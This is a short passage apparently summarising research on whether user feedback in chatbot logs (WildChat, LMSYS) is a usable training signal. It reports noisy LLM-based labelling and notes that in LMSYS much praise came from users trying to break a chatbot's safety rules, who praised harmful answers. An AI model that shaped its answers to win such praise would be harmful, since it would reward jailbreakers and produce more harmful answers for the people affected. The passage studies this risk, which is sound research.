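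The labels were also noisy. The researchers used an LLM to find messages containing feedback, but when they checked this method against their own labels for whole conversations, only 61% of the messages it flagged contained any.

Whether a user's comment was useful depended largely on the quality of the original request. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise had the highest average quality score, so the praise may often reflect a good answer to a demanding question. In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise had the lowest average score, and many came from people trying to make a chatbot break its safety rules. These users praised the chatbot when it gave a harmful answer and encouraged it to continue, so a company that rewarded all praise would train its model to give more harmful answers.
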